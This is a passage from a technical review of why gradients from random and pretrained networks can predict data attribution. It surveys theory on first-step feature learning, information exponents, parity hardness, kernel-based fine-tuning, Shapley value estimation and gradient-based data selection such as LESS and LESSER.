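Let g average to zero. The network's output starts at zero, and the loss is half the squared error, so the error on each example is −y. One hidden ReLU neuron contributes $a\max(0,w\cdot x)$ to the output, where w is a random vector of length 1. The derivative of this contribution with respect to w is ax if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. The first step of gradient descent therefore moves w in the direction

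$$a\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(\beta\cdot x)\,x\,1\{w\cdot x>0\}\big].$$

In high dimensions, a random w is almost perpendicular to β, because their dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. Treat it as exactly zero for now. We can then split x into a part along β, of size z = β·x, a part along w, of size v = w·x, and a remainder. For Gaussian inputs these are independent, so we can average them separately. The part along β gives E[z g(z)] times the probability that the neuron is active, which is 1/2. The part along w gives zero because g averages to zero, and the remainder also averages to zero. The average step is therefore

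$$\frac{a}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)]\;\beta.$$

The number E[z g(z)] is the size of g's linear component. If the label is +1 when z is positive and −1 when it is negative, this number is 0.80 and the step is 0.40aβ. Apart from a, the step does not depend on the neuron's own random weights. Every neuron moves along β, in a direction set by the sign of a. That sign cancels in a dot product of two gradients because a appears in both. Unrelated random networks would therefore share this signal, which fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that averaging over more of them improves attribution scores.

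### When the linear component vanishes

If g(z) = z² − 1, the label stays the same when z changes sign, so E[z g(z)] = 0 and the average step of a neuron exactly perpendicular to β has no component along β. In practice, a neuron has a small overlap m = w·β, and its average step is about 0.80amβ. For inputs with 3,072 values, like the CIFAR-10 images, m is typically about 0.018, so the step along β is about 0.014a, compared with 0.40a in the previous example.

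Theorists describe how hard a target's direction is to detect by expanding g in Hermite polynomials. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated when z comes from a bell curve. The information exponent k is the order of the first polynomial that correlates with g. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the term in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and defined it more generally, by how flat the average loss is around an uninformative start. The useful part of the average gradient is at most of order $m^{k-1}$. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a similar bound for targets that depend on several directions.

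The table applies these results to inputs with 3,072 values, ignoring constants. The last column gives, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples gradient descent needs to find β when it uses each example once.

| Target | Information exponent | Size of the signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of z | 1 | 1 | d, about 3,000 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 0.018 | d log d, about 25,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 0.0003 | d², about 9.4 million |

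Ben Arous and colleagues also proved that when the exponent is 2 or more, training uses almost all the examples to reach a clear overlap with the direction β. After that, the rest of training is fast.

With n training examples, the average gradient also contains sampling noise of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, according to the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025). For 5,000 images with $d = 3{,}072$, this is about 0.78, so only a signal from a linear component could stand out. Photographs vary mostly along far fewer than 3,072 directions, so the noise is probably smaller in practice.

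Transforming the labels can lower the exponent. For example, squaring the labels of the target z³ − 3z lowers it from 3 to 2. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) notes that for almost all common targets, suitable transformations lower the corresponding exponent to 2 or less. This doesn't help the first gradient, which is linear in the labels when the network's output starts at zero, or problems with two classes, where a transformation can only rename the two labels.

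### What a network learns from one step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed the first step for a whole layer of neurons. They let the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of neurons grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, the nonlinearity is smooth with a linear component, and the output weights stay fixed during the step. Ba and colleagues proved that the gradient of the hidden weights is then close to a matrix of rank one, in which every neuron moves along the same direction,

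$$X^{\top}y = \sum_i y_i\,x_i.$$

This direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and it points roughly along the linear component of the target. With equal numbers of cat photographs (labeled +1) and dog photographs (labeled −1), it is proportional to the average cat photograph minus the average dog photograph. Anyone can compute that difference without a network, so finding this direction in a random network's gradient doesn't show that the network contributed anything.

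The step's usefulness depends on its size. After taking the step, Ba and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the hidden neurons' outputs on new data. With a small step, which leaves each neuron close to where it started, the regression did better than one on random features but could not beat the best linear model on the raw inputs. With a step larger by a factor of the square root of the number of neurons, it could beat the linear model for some targets. No regression on the network's starting features or its starting tangent kernel can beat that model when examples and dimensions grow in proportion.

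A rank-one step teaches the network a single direction. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, showed how it can learn several. They considered polynomials of degree p that depend on only r directions of a Gaussian input. They first subtracted the mean and the linear part from the labels, because the linear part would otherwise dominate the gradient. The leading term of a ReLU neuron's average step is then proportional to

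$$\frac{Hw}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. Since the target changes only along the r relevant directions, Hw is a combination of those directions, whatever w is. Different neurons have different random weights, so together their steps cover all r directions, provided that H has rank r.

Damian and colleagues chose a weight decay that removed the starting weights, so after one step the hidden layer consisted only of the gradient. They then trained only the output layer. This procedure needs on the order of $d^2r + dr^p$ examples, while a fixed kernel needs about $d^p$. For a polynomial of degree $p = 4$ in $r = 1$ direction out of $d = 100$, that is about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million. In an experiment with 10 dimensions, the network learned a polynomial of degree 4, while random features and the tangent kernel learned only its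 quadratic part.

The rank condition matters because the leading term vanishes if H is zero. In that case, Damian and colleagues estimate that gradient descent needs at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples for some polynomials of degree p.

These theorems show that the first gradient can contain information that a fixed measure of similarity lacks, but they don't show that later steps continue in the same direction. In the main results of both papers, the hidden layer is trained for only one step, so the first gradient alone determines how that layer changes.

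### Word statistics in a language model's first step

In language tasks, the direction that the labels reveal can be a table of which words occur together. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) studies translation models with attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight each input word gets. These weights are nearly uniform at the start of training, so the paper approximates the model by one that averages the input word vectors and applies a linear layer to predict the output words.

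Let $C_{i,o}$ count how often input word i and output word o occur in the same sentence pair, with each occurrence divided by the length of the input sentence. As the word vectors get longer, the rate at which the model's probability of translating i as o changes at the start of training approaches

$$2\,\big(C_{i,o} - \text{average of } C_{i,o'} \text{ over all output words } o'\big).$$

IBM Model 1, a translation method from the early 1990s, begins with these counts. Suppose the training data consists of two German–English phrase pairs, "der Film" with "the movie" and "der Hund" with "the dog". The table lists the count for each pair of words, followed by the rate of change.

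| Input word | the | movie | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| der | 1 (+0.67) | 0.5 (−0.33) | 0.5 (−0.33) |
| Film | 0.5 (+0.33) | 0.5 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.67) |
| Hund | 0.5 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.67) | 0.5 (+0.33) |

The first step already connects "der" with "the", but it doesn't distinguish between "the" and "movie" as translations of "Film". Each sentence pair adds its own counts, so we can see where every association comes from. For example, only the first pair connects "Film" with "movie".

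Snell and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn word translations before it learns attention. They trained a model with its attention fixed at uniform weights and ranked the input words by how strongly each predicted the correct output. The word that a normally trained model attended to most was in the top 5% of this ranking for 53% of predictions on film reviews and 36% on a German–English translation set, compared with about 5% to 7% by chance. This supports their account of early learning, although the uniform-attention model was fully trained rather than trained for a single step.

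This account also predicts that training can fail when the counts of which input and output words occur together contain no information. This happens when models learn to copy sequences that always contain the same 40 words in different orders, because every input word then occurs with every output word equally often. Some training runs on these sequences never succeeded. When each sequence instead used 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, all 20 runs succeeded.

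Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, carried out a similar analysis for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their transformers have attention layers but no other hidden layers, and they start with very small weights. After s steps of size η, the leading terms are:

| Weights | Size of the leading term | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
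| Output matrix | sη | How often each word directly follows another |
| Value matrices | s(s−1)η²/2 | Which words appear earlier in the text, combined with the word pairs |
| Attention matrices | Of order η⁴, and zero until s = 3 | Which earlier words help to predict the next one |

After one step, only the first row is nonzero. If the weights start at zero, the first gradient for a text is a table of its adjacent word pairs, adjusted so that each row sums to zero. The gradients of two texts have a high dot product if the texts contain the same pairs. An attribution score from this gradient would measure shared phrases, which is close to the similarity account. Larger starting weights, which are common in practice, add random features from all the layers.

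Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model with ordinary hidden layers, word relationships matched the theory closely early in training and then diverged from it, first in the lower layers. A fully trained language model has learned much more than these early statistics.

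The layers also don't all receive useful information at the same time. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to recognize whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. They proved that if attention starts uniform and takes one gradient step before the output layer is trained, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol, however long the output layer then trains. If the output layer takes a step first, a single attention step is enough. The gradient for attention depends on the output weights, which are initially unrelated to the symbol. In an untrained transformer, attribution scores may therefore get more task information from the output layer than from attention.

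### Targets that the average gradient barely reflects

For some tasks, the average gradient contains almost no information about the target at any setting of the parameters. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies one such case, parity functions. The input is a list of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of them is even or odd. Each of the $2^d$ subsets gives a different target.

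Their theorem applies to any finite collection $\mathcal H$ of targets that are uncorrelated with each other over the inputs and have a mean square of at most 1. The loss can be the squared error or, for labels of ±1, a common type of classification loss. The model can have any architecture as long as it is differentiable. If $G^2$ bounds the mean squared length of its output gradient, and someone picks the target h at random from the collection, then

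$$\text{variance of the average loss gradient over the choice of } h \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal H|}.$$

The proof for a squared loss uses the fact that the target affects the average gradient only through its correlation with each entry of the output gradient. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because the squares of its correlations add up to at most its own mean square. Its average squared correlation is therefore at most that mean square divided by the number of targets.

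With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, so changing the target typically changes the gradient by less than G/30,000. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer made no visible progress at around 30 bits.

The product of two values among 100 is also a parity, but there are only 4,950 possible pairs, and the gradient can distinguish between them. For a neuron with random weights of about 0.1 each, the average gradient is about 0.04 for the two relevant weights and 0.0004 for the others. With 5,000 examples, the sampling noise is about 0.01, so the average gradient can reveal which two values matter, even though a similarity comparison weights all 100 equally. This is the clearest case in which the third explanation adds something to the second.

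The parity result also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, extended the bound to targets that are only approximately independent, and pointed out that the gradient may become informative under a different input distribution. For example, if each value is +1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, the product of the first two values correlates with each of them, which gives the target a linear component. Real images and texts are far from uniformly random, so image and text tasks with gradients as uninformative as a large parity's are probably rare.

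*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure of how well a network matches a target before training. For each neuron, it takes the squared correlation between the neuron's output and the target, averaged over random starting weights. The initial alignment is the largest of these averages. If the network's output starts at zero and the loss is half the squared error, a neuron's correlation with the target equals the average gradient for its output weight, with the sign flipped.

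Their theorem covers targets with n inputs of ±1, all equally likely, and a label of ±1. It assumes that the target's alignment with a single random neuron falls faster than any power of 1/n, and that the neuron's nonlinearity meets a technical condition, which ReLU satisfies and polynomials don't. An extended target adds irrelevant inputs to bring the total to $n^{1+\varepsilon}$, for any ε above zero. Under these assumptions, no fully connected network of polynomial size, with independent and identically distributed starting weights, can learn the extended target noticeably better than chance in a polynomial number of steps of noisy gradient descent. The proof doesn't cover the original target.

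This weakly supports the third explanation. It suggests that if a network can learn a task from a random start, its first gradient contains some trace of that task. But the trace can be far too small to detect in a dataset of ordinary size. An alignment of 1/n³ satisfies the condition, and for 3,072 inputs that is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

### From the average gradient to single examples

These theorems concern averages over many examples, but attribution compares the gradients of individual examples, which can contain information that the average lacks. For example, the average gradient is almost the same for every parity, but Abbe and Sandon (2018) note in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that slightly more than n random examples are enough to reconstruct a parity of n bits by solving linear equations. Each example's input and label provide one equation. However, a dot product between two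 gradients doesn't solve equations, so this information is of little use to attribution methods.

For tasks with a linear component, the problem is the reverse, because the average shows the direction clearly while the individual gradients hide it. Take the target that depends on the sign of z, and an active neuron with a = 1. The step for example p is $y_px_p$, and the dot product for p and q is

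$$y_py_q\,(x_p\cdot x_q) = |z_p|\,|z_q| + \text{a term from the other } d-1 \text{ directions}.$$

The first term averages 0.64. The second varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for inputs with 3,072 values. Averaging over more neurons or more random networks doesn't reduce it, because it comes from the inputs themselves. It does shrink if we compare p with the average gradient of many examples:

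| Examples in the average | Mean signal along β | Standard deviation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 55 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The theory therefore applies best to methods that score training examples against the average gradient of a target set, as many data selection methods do. It gives much less reason to expect good scores for individual pairs. Zhang, Wong and colleagues found a similar contrast between groups and single examples with gradients from pretrained models, but those models had already learned useful features, so the result doesn't test this explanation directly.

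Whether the second term counts as noise depends on which input directions the trained network responds to. If it still responds to the whole input, as it would with a fixed kernel, similarity in the other directions is part of the true influence. If it relies on β alone, that similarity is irrelevant and the untrained scores are mostly wrong. So the more completely a network learns the right features, the less well its starting gradients should predict influence between individual pairs, even if the first step pointed in the right direction.

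The LDS results of Zhang and colleagues are also hard to attribute to the average gradient. Each training gradient is the average plus a deviation. For a given test example, the average adds the same constant to every training example's plain dot-product score, which doesn't affect the LDS. Only the deviations affect it, for instance when an example with a large |z| contributes more to the common direction than one near the boundary. TRAK's inverse matrix also reduces the weight of the common direction, yet TRAK was the best of the four methods on untrained networks.

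Parity data would directly test this explanation. Abbe and Sandon trained a network on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, labeled by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. The network learned the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its outputs still depended on its training examples, so an LDS could be measured. If the untrained network's gradients predicted those outputs as well as they do for cats and dogs, the reason could not be that the first gradient step points toward the task.

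## Fourth explanation: pretraining has already built the features

A pretrained network can compare inputs in ways that a random one can't. GPT-2 has trained on millions of web pages, so its activations for "a dull film" and "a tedious movie" are probably similar, though the phrases share only the word "a". Its gradients contain those activations. If fine-tuning reuses the learned features without changing them much, gradients from before fine-tuning should predict influence afterwards. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues found that TRAK scores for GPT-2 were at least as accurate before fine-tuning as after. It can't explain their results for networks with random parameters.

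### Why fine-tuning may stay close to linear

In the first explanation, the kernel stays fixed because the network is very wide. With a pretrained network, it may also stay nearly fixed because the errors are small from the start. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ. The output on q then changes by

$$\nabla f(q)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H_q\,\Delta + \dots,$$

where $H_q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output on q. Linearization keeps only the first term. If the outputs need to change by only a small amount ε, a movement of order ε is enough, and the second term is of order ε². Halving the initial error halves the first term but quarters the second. The output gradients also change only by an amount of order ε, so a network that starts out nearly right stays close to its linearization.

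Malladi, Wettig and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). They call a task natural if the pretrained network's residuals on it, before any fine-tuning, shrink to zero as the network gets wider. They proved that fine-tuning a sufficiently wide network on a natural task leaves its gradients almost unchanged and follows the linearized network.

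This is a strong assumption, because an infinitely wide pretrained network would have to solve the task perfectly without fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues looked for signs of it in two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The average residual was lower in the larger model on four of nine tasks, higher on three and the same on two. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate width, but it gives the assumption little support. The theorem describes one way fine-tuning could be nearly linear, but only experiments can show whether it is.

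### Kernel regression on 14 language tasks

Malladi and colleagues computed the output gradients of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, and fitted a kernel regression to them. They compared its accuracy with that of the fine-tuned model on 14 tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Each training set had 16 or 64 examples per label, and they drew five sets of each size. The same approach had already come within six percentage points of fine-tuning in image recognition.

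The standard way to turn RoBERTa into a classifier is to attach a new output layer, which has learned nothing from pretraining. The other way is to add a prompt, such as "It was" followed by a blank after a film review, and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so the initial errors should be smaller with a prompt. With this one, RoBERTa classified 79% of film reviews correctly before any fine-tuning.

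The table shows accuracy in percent with 64 examples per label and ordinary gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, with prompt | Kernel, with prompt | Fine-tuning, no prompt | Kernel, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 68.9 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
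| Entailment (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| Question types (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

Malladi and colleagues report that, overall, kernel regression with a prompt reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. In the setting shown here, it fell below that threshold on the last three tasks in the table.

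The kernel's accuracy depends more on the wording of the prompt than fine-tuning's does. Malladi and colleagues also tried an empty prompt, which adds only the blank. With 16 film reviews per label, this lowered the accuracy of fine-tuning only from 89.0% to 88.1%, but lowered the kernel's from 88.3% to 78.3%. Fine-tuning can apparently make up for an awkward prompt by changing the network's features, which a fixed kernel can't do.

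Malladi and colleagues also blame poor prompts for the failures. The prompt for question types was just a blank and a colon. The prompt for MNLI and SNLI put "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" between the two sentences, and "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results, and some of their numbers don't fit it. The kernel did equally well on news topics with and without a prompt. On question types it did better without one, but if pretraining is what matters, even a merely uninformative prompt should beat the new output layer used in its place.

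Malladi and colleagues separately tested whether fine-tuning itself was nearly linear, since good accuracy doesn't prove that it was. They put the fine-tuned parameters into the Taylor expansion around the pretrained parameters and measured the accuracy of this linearized model. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 79.0% before fine-tuning to 88.6% for the linearized model and 89.3% for the fine-tuned model, so the linear part accounts for 93% of the improvement. It accounts for 35% on MNLI and 26% on SNLI.

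Malladi and colleagues say that fine-tuning shows kernel behavior if it meets three conditions. Kernel regression must reach 90% of the fine-tuned performance, the linearized model must recover at least half of the improvement, and the kernel's entries must change by less than twice their size on average. Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently. They chose the thresholds by hand, and the last one is lenient, since a kernel could pass even if fine-tuning doubled most of its entries.

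More training data makes the approximation worse on some tasks. On paraphrase recognition (MRPC), the kernel was 0.5 points behind fine-tuning with 16 examples per label, 3.6 points behind with 64, and 8.5 points behind with 512. On film reviews, it was never more than a point behind. If the fourth explanation is correct, attribution scores from a pretrained model should be most accurate when the model can almost do the task already and fine-tuning is short.

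Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update using past gradients. Early in training, Adam moves each parameter by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues showed that the kernel for these updates is $\nabla f(q)\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla f(p))$. On most tasks this kernel did about as well as the ordinary kernel. On question types its accuracy was only about 21%, possibly because it isn't symmetric and needs an unusual regression method.

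### From predictions to the value of each example

Kernel regression lets us "retrain" a model on thousands of different subsets with little compute. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate Shapley values. To compute the Shapley value of a training example p, we add the training examples one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition, and record how much the test accuracy changes when p is added. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. If the training set contains two copies of the same example, each gets half the credit, while leave-one-out influence would give both almost none.

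With actual fine-tuning, even a rough estimate takes thousands of runs. FreeShap, a method from Wang and colleagues, computes the pretrained model's tangent kernel once. The kernel for any subset of the training data is a block of the full kernel, so kernel regression on that block can replace each fine-tuning run.

Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with Shapley values from real fine-tuning runs of BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa. They used 500 training examples per task and compared the values of 50 of them. Their baseline was an alternative to full fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains on each example only once.

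| Task | FreeShap, Pearson | FreeShap, Spearman | One pass of training, Pearson | One pass of training, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

This is some of the most direct evidence for the fourth explanation, because the kernel comes entirely from the pretrained model and the reference values come from fine-tuned ones. The true agreement may be higher, since the reference values are estimates from a limited number of random orders. However, Shapley values include the effect of adding an example to very small training sets, and fine-tuning on a few examples probably changes the network less, which favors the kernel.

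The correlations are lowest for film reviews, where the kernel matched fine-tuned accuracy best in the RoBERTa experiments. The two papers used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a kernel can predict the outcome of training well and still estimate each example's contribution less accurately.

*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) proved that this can happen. Suppose that training examples A and B both have the label 1, a kernel value of 0.5 with q and a kernel value of 0 with each other, and that the ridge is 0.1. Each example then contributes 0.5 / (k + 0.1) to the prediction for q, where k is the example's kernel value with itself. The table shows two kernels that differ only in their values of k for A and B.

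| | A with itself | B with itself | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Prediction for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kernel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second kernel | 0.525 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

With either kernel, the model predicts 1 when it trains on A and B together, so this prediction alone can't distinguish the kernels. But removing A lowers the prediction by 0.5 with the first kernel and by 0.8 with the second.

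Shin and colleagues encountered the problem while making FreeShap faster. FreeShap has to solve a system of equations for every subset, with as many equations as the subset has examples. They replaced the kernel matrix K with a low-rank approximation L, which reduces each system to a fixed small size. If L is close to K, the Shapley values are safe. For n training examples and a squared-error measure of performance, the error in any example's value is at most

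$$C\,\frac{1+\log n}{n}\,\lVert K-L\rVert,$$

where C doesn't depend on n and the norm is the largest eigenvalue of K − L in absolute value. The factor 1/n is important because the n values add up to the model's total improvement, so a typical value is itself of order 1/n.

No such guarantee exists if L only gives similar predictions. Shin and colleagues constructed cases for the Nyström method, which builds L from randomly selected columns of the kernel. In these cases, L almost always preserves the full model's predictions exactly, but the values of some training examples are wrong by a fixed proportion, however large the dataset. In an experiment with BERT and 2,000 film reviews, the Nyström method and an approximation built from the kernel's leading eigenvectors had similar prediction errors, but the eigenvector approximation gave more accurate Shapley values.

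When it used eigenvectors, the faster version of FreeShap selected training data about as well as the original and was up to 22 times as fast. In most tests, it needed only one eigenvector for every 100 training examples. Shin and colleagues also tested Llama-2, a much larger model than BERT. But they judged the selected data by the accuracy of a kernel regression, not a fine-tuned model, so these tests don't show whether the kernel describes fine-tuning at that scale. Wang and colleagues did retrain Llama-2 after removing the examples that FreeShap scored highest. Accuracy fell faster than with the other attribution methods, most clearly on the entailment task.

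### Does data selection need a warm-up?

Data selection tests pretrained gradients on larger models, though less directly. LESS, the method from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, selects instructions with responses that should improve a model at a particular task. The user provides a few examples of that task. LESS then works in four steps:

1. It trains the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the available data and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. This is the warm-up. It uses LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them.
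2. At each checkpoint, it computes the update that Adam would make for every training example and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. It compares each update with the average gradient of the task examples.
4. It selects the 5% of training examples with the highest scores.

If $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint i, $\eta_i$ is the learning rate and Γ is Adam's update, the score of p for q is

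$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L(q;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(p;\theta_i)\big).$$

This is TracIn adapted to Adam, with cosine similarity in place of the dot product. Each gradient is an average over the words of a response, and averages over fewer words tend to have larger magnitudes, so dot products would favor short responses.

Xia and colleagues give two reasons for the warm-up. Adam's update depends on running averages of earlier gradients, which don't come with a published model. TracIn also needs checkpoints from the training run it describes, but that run can't begin until someone has selected the data. The warm-up, a short run on randomly chosen data, stands in for that run.

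To see whether the warm-up was necessary, they also selected data with gradients from models that had no warm-up. The table shows the average result on three benchmarks after training Llama-2-7B on the selected data.

| Source of the scores | Average result |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B without warm-up | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat without warm-up | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the data, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
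| Warm-up on 5% of the data, four checkpoints | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on all the data, four checkpoints | 50.5 |
| Warm-up on all the data, four checkpoints, ordinary gradients instead of Adam's updates | 49.7 |

Without the warm-up, selecting examples by their gradients was hardly better than selecting them at random. On its own, this is strong evidence against the fourth explanation, at least for instruction data. Xia and colleagues call the warm-up crucial and suggest that the gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning.

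But the comparison changes three things at once. Without a warm-up, there is only one set of parameters instead of four checkpoints, and there are no running averages for Adam, so the version without a warm-up uses ordinary gradients. In the table, using one checkpoint instead of four loses 1.5 points, and using ordinary gradients instead of Adam's updates loses 0.8. If these losses are additive, they account for 2.3 of the 3.1 points between the second row and the full method. That leaves about 0.8 points for the warm-up itself, which is not much more than the typical variation between random seeds on a single benchmark.

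Zhang, Wong and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with their method LESSER, which uses only the pretrained model's output layer. This layer's gradient depends only on the residual and the activations at each token. Both are available once the model has made its predictions, so LESSER doesn't need backpropagation. Computing the features for the whole instruction pool took about 3 hours on one processor, compared with 56 hours for LESS.

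On average, LESSER's results were closer to those of LESS than to those of RDS+, which compares activations alone, or random selection. The average gaps were 1.3, 2.2 and 2.6 points, respectively. These are absolute differences, so they don't show which method scored higher.

The two papers are hard to reconcile completely. Xia and colleagues trained with LoRA, while Zhang, Wong and colleagues trained all the parameters. The two groups also used different data, different layers and different rules for turning scores into a selection. The experiment with Llama3-8B-Instruct that varied only whether there was a warm-up stage found little difference, which agrees better with LESSER.

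### Similar batches from different examples

LESSER and LESS mostly choose different examples, but their 128-example batches would move the pretrained model in similar directions. With the mean gradient subtracted, the median cosine similarity was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for RDS+ and about zero for random batches. Two LESS batches had a similarity of 0.53, which is a reasonable upper limit.

Averaging can produce this agreement even when single gradients have little in common. Suppose 1% of the squared length of each selected gradient lies along one useful direction and the rest is unrelated between examples. Two single gradients have an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. Averaging a batch of 128 divides the squared length of the unrelated part by 128, so the averages of two such batches have a similarity of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/128), or about 0.56. Pretrained gradients can therefore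 be good enough to choose a batch but too noisy to explain the influence of one example.

The effect of the selection also appears very early in fine-tuning. With data selected by LESSER, a median of 84% of the total reduction in loss on the task examples occurred in the first 10 of 80 updates, compared with 82% for LESS and 35% for random data. So with selected data, most of the reduction happens while the parameters are still close to their pretrained values. We would expect this if gradients at those values were a good guide to the whole run, although a lower loss doesn't always lead to better answers.

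If pretraining builds the features, better pretrained models should give better scores. Xia and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. They used three of the models to select data for a question-answering benchmark and trained five Pythia models on each selection. The five models averaged 13.3 with data selected using the 14-million-parameter model, 13.7 using the 410-million-parameter model, and 17.9 using the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 12.4 for random data. But Llama-2-7B, trained on the same selections, scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data. Xia and colleagues ran each combination only once and warmed up all the selection models, so this is weak evidence. A more direct test would compute TRAK scores from GPT-2 with its pretrained parameters and from the same architecture with random parameters, then compare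 both sets of scores against the same fine-tuned models.

### Why the top-scoring examples can make a bad training set

Scores can be correct and still produce a poor selection. Wang and colleagues found that training BERT on the 2% of film reviews that influence functions scored highest raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, while training on a random 2% raised it by 19.7 points. One likely reason is redundancy, since the highest-scoring examples often resemble each other.

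*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Many companies publish a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning but keep the fine-tuning data secret. Morris and colleagues tried to find public texts that would have the same effect as the secret data. They subtracted the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones to find the direction fine-tuning had moved the model, then looked for texts whose gradients would move it the same way. Like LESSER, the method uses only the last layer's gradients.

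In the main experiment, a medium-sized GPT-2 was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of a classification task. The fine-tuned model then labeled 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 1,000 of these were selected. The table shows the accuracy in percent of a new model trained on the selected passages.

| Task | Random passages | Best individual matches | Best individual matches, equal numbers per class | Best joint match | Real training data |
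|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6 | 48.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2 | 20.5 | 40.0 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2 | 53.2 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

Choosing the passages that individually matched best worked worse than choosing at random on all three tasks. On news topics and encyclopedia categories, choosing equal numbers from each class recovered most of the lost performance, so one problem was that the best matches came from too few classes. But the large improvement came from matching passages jointly, by adding them one at a time so that the sum of their gradients points in the right direction.

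For example, suppose that fine-tuning moved two parameters in the direction (1, 1). Passages a and b would both move the model by (3, 1), and passage c would move it by (0, 3). Their dot products with the target are 4, 4 and 3, so ranking the passages individually selects a and b. Their sum, (6, 2), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target. The sum of a and c, (3, 4), has a similarity of 0.99. Although c has the lowest score, it combines better with a because it moves the second parameter, which a moves too little.

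This works only if the joint method compares directions. Morris and colleagues write their objective as a plain dot product, but the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so maximizing it would select a and b again. Their program presumably normalizes the sum in some way.

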